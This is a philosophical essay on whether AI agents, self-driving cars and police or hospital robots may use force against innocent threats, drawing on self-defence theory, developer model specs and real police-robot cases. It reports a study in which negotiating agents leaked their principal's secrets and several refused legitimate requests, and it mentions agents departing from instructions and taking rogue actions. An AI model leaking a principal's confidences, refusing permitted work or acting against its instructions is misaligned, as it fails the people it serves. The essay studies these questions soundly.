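Suppose the man at the bottom of the well has an AI agent, software that carries out tasks for him without step-by-step instructions, and it controls the ray gun at the top. If Thomson is right that anyone may shoot the falling woman, it makes little difference that the shooter is a machine. Saying that software has a permission may sound odd, so we can ask instead whether people may set it to fire. On Thomson's view they may, but on McMahan's they normally may not.

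An AI agent needs separate treatment only if the man's permission is a prerogative. In that case, because the agent's own life is not at stake, it could act on his permission only if it had a special relationship with him, he had vested the permission in it, or it was nothing more than his tool.

### Loyalty by design

Designers can make an AI system favour its user. *Love for Believable AI* (2026) treats such partiality as a feature that needs explicit controls. A fixed constant caps how much better the system treats its user than other people, and the system must not treat strangers worse than it would without the partiality. Shooting the falling woman would break that second rule.

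Without the rule, the constant creates a problem for anyone who thinks attachment can permit killing. If a strong enough attachment permitted a system to kill for its user, a manufacturer could make killing permissible by raising the constant. Parents' love also has causes and is no less valued for that, but a manufacturer chooses the constant and has to justify that choice to the strangers the system may endanger.

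Lazar's account also requires the relationship to be mutual. A system might store years of conversations with its user, but if it feels nothing for him, the relationship is as one-sided as the man's friendship with the colleague who barely remembers his name.

A professional duty doesn't depend on feelings. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents act as fiduciaries, which means acting in their users' best interests as a guardian does for a child. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that developers should train agents to be loyal to their principals unless this would break the law. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for "law-following" agents, which would refuse illegal orders from their principals and so avoid becoming "AI henchmen".

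These duties, like the bodyguard's contract, don't reduce what anyone owes the falling woman. Obeying the law doesn't always protect the innocent either. Under the Model Penal Code, an agent that follows the law could apparently shoot the psychotic attacker in the lift, and it would have no clear rule to follow in the well case.

### Agreement, recognition and publicity

If the relationship does not give the agent a permission, the man might vest his own permission in the agent. The first of Bazargan-Forward's conditions for vesting is agreement. Garcia-Godinez thinks that a proxy must accept the role rather than have it imposed, and that only something that can act intentionally on its own decisions can accept it. Software therefore needs to do more than print the words "I accept". On this view, a dog cannot be a proxy, even though its owner may have to pay for the damage it does.

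AI agents are harder to classify than dogs because they choose between options and sometimes refuse requests. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) draws on a decade of research into systems that deliberately depart from their users' instructions for safety or to follow moral norms. But if training has made a system accept almost any role from almost any user, the system has not agreed to protect the man the way a bodyguard has.

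Perhaps an AI agent need only satisfy the purposes of the condition, which are to prevent self-appointment and conscription. The man appoints the agent when he switches it on, and if it has no interests, he does not wrong it by conscripting it. This answer fails if the agent does have interests. The company that supplies the agent could agree in its place, but then the company would be the proxy, and the agent would be its means of protecting him.

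A proxy must also recognise the principal's claim and act on it. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether agents can stay loyal to one person while talking to another whose interests conflict. In one example, an agent selling a used car tells the buyer that the owner would take $12,000, though she had asked it to keep that secret, and then gives in to an offer of $11,500. Of 13 leading models, nine failed the principal in at most 19.5 per cent of trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused the principal's legitimate requests. The prompts and training they tried could reduce leaks or refusals, but reducing one increased the other.

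So most of these models can usually keep track of whom they represent, which is part of what recognition requires. But the trials concern secrets and bargaining, and they do not show what an agent would do to a stranger whose death would save its principal.

It can also be unclear who the agent's principal is. *AI Agents and the Law* discusses a shopping agent whose platform has instructed it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. A company has no life at stake in the well, and an agent that fired because a company had told it to would not be acting on the man's prerogative.

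Publicity is the easiest condition for a machine to meet, because its manufacturer can publish its rules and the machine can carry proof of whom it acts for. But a digital credential can prove that the man told the agent to fire without proving that he was morally permitted to do so.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), a draft internet standard, shows what technical authorisation involves. If someone asks an agent to arrange a car rental and it engages a second agent from another company, each may pass on no more authority than it received. The rental service must reject the request if any step in the chain widened that authority. It would make sense to limit vested prerogatives in the same way. If the man let the agent give his life three times the normal weight, a second system enlisted by the agent could not give it four times the normal weight.

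Even if an agent met all three conditions, the falling woman might have vested her own prerogative in another copy of the same model, from the same company. One copy would then fire to save the man while the other tried to jam the gun to save her. Cheap protective agents would ease Bazargan-Forward's worry that the rich would hire every rescuer, but the result might then depend on whose copy was faster, and rich people could buy speed. The company could not defend itself by saying that it was only carrying out a customer's wishes, because it would also be carrying out another customer's opposite wishes.

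### The agent as a tool

Vesting would be unnecessary if the agent were only a tool, because a tool such as a ray gun needs no permission of its own. If the man with broken hands could fire his gun by voice command, he would be the one who fired it, and his prerogative would cover the shot.

It is less clear who acts if the man gave no instruction for the case. Suppose he told the agent months ago to keep him safe, and he is unconscious when the woman falls. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns agents that test computer defences, borrows an analogy from the law of principals and agents, on which a user who delegates authority to an autonomous system remains responsible for what it foreseeably does. That may settle who owes the woman's family compensation, but it does not show that the man killed her, because people can be liable for harm they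 did not do themselves, as a dog's owner may be for a bite.

An example from Garcia-Godinez suggests a better test. A company authorises a spokesperson to announce a new policy but does not tell her what words to use, and she uses derogatory language. The company has announced the policy but may not be the author of the insults. Similarly, the man's general instruction might make him the author of his protection but not of the killing. If he had instead set the agent to shoot anyone who fell towards him, the killing would be much easier to attribute to him, even if he was unconscious when it happened.

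Without such a setting, the agent falls back on the developer's choices. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models acting as agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In an earlier version of those rules, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. That is good advice for an agent booking a flight, but there is no time to ask when someone is already falling.

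Engineers who decided in advance that the agent would fire are in the same position as the stranger at the top of the well, because their own lives are not at stake. If the behaviour emerged from training without anyone deciding on it, it is hard to see whose prerogative could permit the shot.

### What developers tell their models

Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should treat people other than the user. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of its rules in October 2026. These rules are based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending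 to the circumstances of the people affected.

The falling woman's interests would count under both of these values. The Spec's chain of command determines whose instructions prevail when they conflict, but it does not apply to her because she is not instructing the model. The values, as OpenAI has announced them, do not determine whether a user's life may count for more than hers. A choice between two innocent lives is among the most difficult cases, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

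Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude, the company's AI model, to help the people it works for and society as a whole while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. When a request could harm a third party, it asks Claude to use its judgment to weigh the benefits against the harms. This looks more like a lesser-evil test than a prerogative, because it does not tell Claude to count benefits to the user several times over. With one life on each side, such a test would give Claude no reason to fire.

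Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a model for protective equipment might follow different rules. Neither company's general principles distinguish an innocent threat to the user from a bystander, although Quong and Frowe both rely on that distinction.

### A car that can save its passenger

The distinction matters for self-driving cars. Suppose a lorry sheds its load in front of a car with one passenger, who will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian.

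The passenger probably has no permission to pass on to the car, because the pedestrian threatens nobody. Even Quong's means principle seems to forbid the swerve, since the car needs the stretch of pavement on which the pedestrian is standing, just as someone fleeing a murderer needs the hiker's stretch of the bridge. Quong's case of the trapped child suggests that the swerve is permissible, but anyone who accepts Thomson's verdict on turning a trolley to save yourself will think the passenger is not permitted to swerve.

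In another case, the brakes fail, and the car will run over a pedestrian on a crossing unless it turns into a wall and kills its passenger. Now the passenger's own car is the threat. He is less responsible than McMahan's careful driver because he is not driving, but he chose to ride in a car knowing that cars sometimes fail. If that choice makes him liable, the car should hit the wall. If it does not, and he has a prerogative strong enough to justify killing, he may keep the car on course. The pedestrian may then disable the car, even though this will kill him.

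Whatever the passenger is permitted to do, a manufacturer has to consider everyone its rule will affect, as a government does when it writes rules for its police. The manufacturer writes the rule before anyone is in danger, and it has no life of its own to favour. Suppose everyone in a town walks and rides equally often. A rule that favours the passenger when one life is at stake on each side leaves everyone's chances of survival unchanged, but a rule that would kill two pedestrians to save one passenger lowers them.

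In a real town, some people never ride in such cars. A rule that favoured passengers would put these people at risk without benefiting them, so they could reasonably object to it even when the same number of people would be harmed either way. A manufacturer may expect cars that protect their passengers to sell better, but that doesn't answer the objection.

German criminal law would also treat the passenger and the engineer differently. If the passenger grabbed the wheel to save himself or his daughter, section 35 might excuse him for killing the pedestrian. An engineer who had written a rule to protect customers could not claim that excuse, because the customers would not be people close to the engineer and no danger would have been present when the rule was written. Section 34 would not justify killing one person to save another either. Whether the engineer had committed an offence at all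 would depend on other questions, such as what the engineer knew and intended.

### An innocent owner's infected computer

Criminals have secretly taken over a woman's home computer and are using it to attack a clinic's network. The clinic's defensive agent could disable the computer, but this might destroy her files. She is as innocent as the falling woman, but she stands to lose property instead of her life.

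This makes the case easier to justify without appealing to inheritance. If the attack has cut doctors off from records they need to keep a patient alive, destroying some holiday photographs is clearly the lesser evil. The agent would not need to favour the clinic, and a stranger's agent could act for the same reason. The woman would still have a claim to compensation, because she did nothing to lose her right to her files.

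The prerogative would matter more if the target were a shop that stood to lose £1,000 in sales. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that harming an innocent person counts four times and that the shopkeeper may count his own losses five times. He could then impose a loss of up to £1,250 on the woman to save himself £1,000, whereas a stranger could impose only £250. It seems plainly wrong for him to do that. The extra weight people may give to their own lives therefore probably does not extend to their sales, in which case the shop's agent has no special permission to inherit.

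Even the clinic's agent may be mistaken about what it is disabling, since the computer might also be monitoring a sick relative at home. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* warns that AI agents' unpredictability makes it harder to establish whether a target is legitimate.

There may also be a less harmful way to stop the attack. The clinic might be able to block the traffic, or the woman's internet provider might be able to disconnect her. On Eggert's target-centred version of necessity, the agent may not destroy her files if the provider can and will act in time. Someone could also tell her about the attack. Unlike a person in mid-air, she can unplug her computer, and if she refuses, she becomes responsible for what it does next.

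The law is a separate obstacle, because many countries make it a crime to interfere with another person's computer without authorisation. The clinic cannot give that authorisation. Garcia-Godinez points out that a person who does not own a house cannot authorise an estate agent to sell it. Hassan's rules limit technical authorisation in the same way, since no link in the chain may grant a capability that the previous link lacked. The agent could therefore be morally justified in disabling the computer without having the authority to do it.

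A general defence of necessity, such as section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, might protect the people who deployed the agent if a patient's life was at stake. It would be much less likely to protect the shop. How the law of principals and agents would apply is less certain. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recommends using this law as a guide to harms that developers should prevent, including rogue actions and unclear authority, but not applying it directly to AI agents.

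The woman might have her own defensive agent. It would detect an intrusion from the clinic and, if it followed the same policy, might disable the clinic's systems in return. Each agent would be protecting an innocent principal from what looked like an attack, and the exchange could end before anyone at the clinic or in the woman's home knew about it. This is a strong reason to require an agent to contact the owner or her internet provider before it touches her computer, unless waiting would put somebody's life at risk.

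## May police and security robots use force on innocent threats?

Suppose the police send a robot to the theatre instead of an officer, and its operator is several miles away. The man in the psychotic episode turns from the singer and runs at the robot with his knife. An officer standing there might have shot him to save her own life, but now nobody's life is in danger. As Enemark (2021) writes in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, an officer who acts through a machine "need not act in self-defense". Any defensive force the operator uses has to be in defence of somebody else.

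The main accounts of self-defence do not permit killing someone to stop an attack on the robot alone. This includes Thomson's, which permits the most killing of innocent threats. In an interview for Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop*, the philosopher Ryan Jenkins said that the argument for lethal force becomes much weaker, and may disappear, when the threat is only to an object. In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh (2016) infers that if the law treats robots merely as property, they should not be permitted to defend themselves against people. Joh leaves open whether the law should treat them that way, and considers letting a robot use proportionate non-lethal force if a human authorises it.

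Protecting the robot can still matter if it is blocking the man's way to the singer and he will reach her once he has disabled it, because force that saves the robot then also saves her. The operator is then like the stranger at the top of the well. On Thomson's view, the operator may shoot the man if nothing less will stop him. But if strangers do not share the victim's permission, the robot is permitted less force than an officer whose own life is in danger. In the illustrative model, the officer may kill one innocent attacker to save herself, whereas the operator may break the man's arm to save the singer but may kill him only to save at least four people.

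A police department has less latitude to use force when it keeps its officers out of danger. This may seem perverse, but the officer's prerogative was a permission to save her own life, and sending a robot instead has already done that. Oliver (2021), in *When the Police Must Retreat*, points out that officers may legally use deadly force in self-defence rather than abandon an attempt to enforce the law. An officer could therefore end up killing a man who attacks only people who enter his flat. If a robot goes in and he attacks it, the police have no such reason to kill him.

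### Acting for the victim or for the state

One reply is that the robot acts for the singer, so her prerogative covers what it does. This is plausible if she owns the robot and has set it to protect her, assuming that a machine can act on a person's permission. But a police robot also serves the man with the knife, and the singer never appointed it. The police could presume that every victim would appoint the robot. However, if the man has a prerogative to resist, they could equally presume that he would too, and the robot cannot act for both of them.

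The other reply is that the robot acts for the state, which may authorise force that private citizens may not use. But the state has no life of its own to favour, and it owes protection to both people. It also cannot easily justify the shot as part of a policy, because killing one innocent attacker to save one victim saves no lives overall, and the prospect of being shot is unlikely to deter a man who thinks he is fighting demons. The policy would also shift risk onto people with psychotic illnesses, who could reasonably object.

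The law is more permissive. The European Convention's exception for defending people from unlawful violence, which Enemark quotes, requires the killing to be "absolutely necessary" but does not require the defender to be in danger. In the United States, the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, wrote after the Dallas killing described below that it generally makes no legal difference whether police kill with a robot or a firearm. But under *Graham v. Connor*, courts must adopt the perspective of a reasonable officer "on the scene". Enemark notes that on a strict reading, an operator who is elsewhere cannot use this defence. The Court is unlikely to have intended that reading, because it would deny the defence even to an operator who had stopped a murderer.

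Joh asks whether courts should apply the same standard to robots as to police officers. Courts defer to officers partly because frightened people make mistakes when they have to decide in a split second. A robot feels no fear, and an operator at a desk has less to fear, so a court could reasonably apply a stricter standard to force used by either.

### What a robot can do instead of shooting

Using a robot also changes how much force is necessary. A robot can stand in a doorway for hours, and no one is hurt if an attacker stabs it. A police officer doesn't have to sacrifice her life to spare an attacker, but a department has little excuse for refusing to sacrifice a machine. Enemark describes how police in Northern Ireland used much less force after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. Those officers were still in some danger, so removing the danger might reduce force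 further. A robot's operator can give a warning through a loudspeaker and take time to see whether a man is holding a gun or a phone.

According to a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, a robot that can deliver a lethal weapon can usually deliver tear gas or a flashbang instead. This makes lethal force by a robot harder to justify than the same force by an officer who has only a gun.

But waiting doesn't help the singer if the man will reach her in seconds. A drone may also have fewer mild options than an officer. Enemark notes that it cannot push someone with an open palm, hold an arm behind a back or put on handcuffs, so its force has to begin with stun guns, rubber bullets or chemical sprays. These are not always safe. Joh cites at least 48 deaths in 2015 in incidents where police used Tasers. On Eggert's target-centred version of necessity, the operator is not permitted to stun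 the man if two officers are about to restrain him by hand.

The machine may also make things worse. A flying device with a siren is unlikely to calm someone who believes that demons are chasing him, and the operator may find it harder to judge his state of mind through a camera than an officer would in person.

### Recognising an innocent threat

Designers who want to limit what a robot does to innocent threats seem to need a way to identify them. In *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) uses the term "deadly design problem" for the problem of designing robots that might use violence on people. Engineers might build a system that recognises raised hands, but Asaro thinks much of the law on police force is subtler than that. Asaro calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force on humans. *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, Asaro's conference paper from the same year,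 lists people whom police need to recognise as requiring special consideration, including children, people with mental illnesses and people who are deaf.

Coercion may be even harder to see. A hostage whose captor forces her to point a gun at the police looks much like his accomplice.

A robot may mistake someone harmless for a threat. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a hypothetical case in which a police drone searches an abandoned building where people are playing a game with toy guns. The drone sees a woman shoot a man and fires a Taser at her. The paper also gives real examples of human error. Three Swedish officers killed a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun, and an American officer fired at an autistic man, believing the man was holding his own therapist hostage.

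Machines might eventually make fewer of these mistakes than people do, but a good test of this would have to include toy guns, confused patients and hostages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, observed in June 2026 that online demonstrations of one company's school-defence drones showed them crashing into stationary mannequins. Such demonstrations don't test whether a drone can judge when to hit someone. Requiring a human to approve each use of force is only a partial answer because, as Joh argues, the human may not understand how the software reached its recommendation.

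Designers could avoid some of the problem by having robots treat every attacker as innocent. If a robot never used more force than a stranger may use on an innocent threat, it would not need to determine whether an attacker was a child, delusional or acting under coercion. It would still have to distinguish threats from harmless people, and it would fail to save some people from murderers who could be stopped only by a lethal shot.

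### Dallas, San Francisco and the school drones

In July 2016, Micah Johnson killed five police officers in Dallas and wounded nine other people in a 45-minute gun battle, according to *Autonomous Platforms in U.S. Law Enforcement* (2018). About two hours later, the police sent a bomb-disposal robot into the garage where he was and detonated the explosive it carried, killing him. Joh describes this as the first time American police deliberately used a robot to kill. The police chief, David Brown, decided to use the robot, and officers controlled it remotely.

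Johnson was a culpable attacker, so almost everyone would agree that a third party could permissibly kill him if necessary. The Dallas case therefore doesn't show whether police may use a robot to kill an innocent threat. It does raise the question of whether killing him was necessary, since the police might have been able to send in gas instead of a bomb.

In late 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use ground robots for lethal force, as CNAS's *How ‘Killer Robots’ Can Help Us Learn from Mistakes* (2023) recounts. Someone's death had to be imminent, and officers had to have tried other kinds of force or de-escalation without success. The police, not the robots' software, would make the decision. These conditions didn't depend on whether the attacker was responsible for the threat, so the policy could have applied to innocent threats, such as a man in a psychotic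 episode. After a public outcry, the board voted a week later to ban lethal force by robots.

Security companies have mostly used robots to watch and report. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) describes the Cobalt robot, which patrols offices and alerts a human if it finds an open window or an intruder. Joh mentions a more forceful Chinese model, AnBot, which patrols by itself but uses its electric riot-control device only when a remote operator tells it to.

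American schools have begun to install drones that use force. At least nine schools were getting drones made by the company Mithril Defense in July 2026, according to ABC7's *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026). Florida was the first state to fund and test such a programme, as LaGrone (2026) reports in *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. At Deltona High School in Florida, remote pilots can use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and the company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*

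A school shooter may be a child or severely ill, but drone pilots don't need to settle whether he is responsible before they use pepper gel on him. If the gel works, an hour of pain for him could save several lives, so using it is clearly the lesser evil. The EFF's objections concern whether the drones work and whom else they might hurt. Nobody has shown that the drones stop real attackers, and a gunman who shoots at one might hit a student running away behind it. Until there is better evidence, a police officer at the school cannot assume that a drone makes shooting unnecessary.

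### Laws and manufacturers' promises

Enemark reports that several US states had already banned armed drones altogether when North Dakota passed the first law favouring police drones with "nonlethal" weapons. Guariglia (2026) therefore overgeneralises about some states in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, which says that people across the United States are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. In 2017, a Connecticut bill would have exempted police, in limited circumstances, from a ban on drones with deadly weapons, but it failed in committee.

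Other proposals differ on whether to restrict the police. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) supported a bill to stop New York City police from using armed robots. A later New York State bill was meant to restrict civilians, while one in Montana would have covered everyone, including local police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. In Congress, the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025 would make it easier for police to use drones in critical situations. The National Police Association, a non-profit that campaigns for law enforcement, supports it.

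Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots* described a bill that would have banned robots with mounted weapons and stopped police from using such machines to restrain people. The EFF would also ban less-lethal force by robots, including pepper spray and deliberate collisions. These broader bans could prevent a robot from using the mild force that is easiest to justify against an innocent threat. But police who have a robot with pepper spray may use it on people who threaten nobody, and a complete ban may be easier to enforce.

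Manufacturers' promises offer less protection than laws because companies can change their promises. According to the ACLU of Florida, one maker of robot dogs forbids customers to arm them and threatens to revoke the licences of those who do. Its competitor Ghost Robotics has built a robot dog that carries a rifle for the military. Axon paused its plan for Taser drones in schools after a public backlash. In June 2026, the EFF reported that Adam Bry, the chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, had called it "misguided" for companies to ban particular uses of their drones. Bry was answering a question about the military, but Skydio also supplies many police departments.

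### A nurse, a patient and a knife

A hospital patient wakes up delirious after an operation, believes a nurse has come to poison him and takes a knife from his dinner tray. A guard in another building controls a security robot in the corridor. The robot has a loudspeaker, a padded arm and a stun gun.

Cooney and colleagues discuss robots that would defend people as a secondary task, such as care robots that happen to be present during an attack. They define robot self-defence as force that protects "a person in the robot's care" from immediate danger when safe retreat is impossible. They leave out robots that defend only themselves, because robots can be repaired or replaced. In their online survey, people in Japan and the United States accepted the idea of robots defending people. Their definition does not settle whom the hospital's robot should favour, because the robot arguably has both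 the nurse and the patient in its care.

If the nurse can get to the door, the guard should move the robot between the nurse and the patient and let him stab it. The guard may not stun him just to save the hospital the cost of repairing the robot. If the nurse is trapped against the wall, the guard may use the robot to grab the patient's arm, just as any stranger could grab it, even if this breaks his wrist.

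Now suppose the robot's arm cannot reach him. Because he is old and has just had surgery, the stun gun has a one in ten chance of killing him. In the illustrative model, harming an innocent person counts four times, so this risk counts as 0.4 of a death. The guard gives both lives their normal weight and may therefore fire only if doing so would reduce the nurse's chance of dying by at least 40 percentage points. If the nurse were holding the stun gun and could count their own life five times, a reduction of 8 points would be enough. If the nurse could vest half of that weight in the guard, the guard would need a reduction of 16 points.

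So if firing would reduce the nurse's risk by 20 points, the nurse could fire, but the guard could do so only as the nurse's proxy. Pressing an alarm button might not make the guard a proxy, because the hospital provides the button to summon help, not to put the nurse's life ahead of a patient's. On Thomson's view, the guard doesn't need to be a proxy. The Model Penal Code would also let the guard defend the nurse, because the patient's delirium does not make his attack lawful.

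The hospital can make this choice less likely by giving confused patients plastic cutlery. It can also tell the robot guard which patients are delirious, which police on a street often cannot know. But medical records will not show who is attacking whom. By the time the robot enters the room, the nurse may have wrestled the knife away, so the camera would show a nurse holding a knife over a frightened old man. If the robot stunned the nurse, it would be making the same kind of mistake as Gerald Young. Unless someone is about to be stabbed, the robot should first ask over the loudspeaker what has happened.
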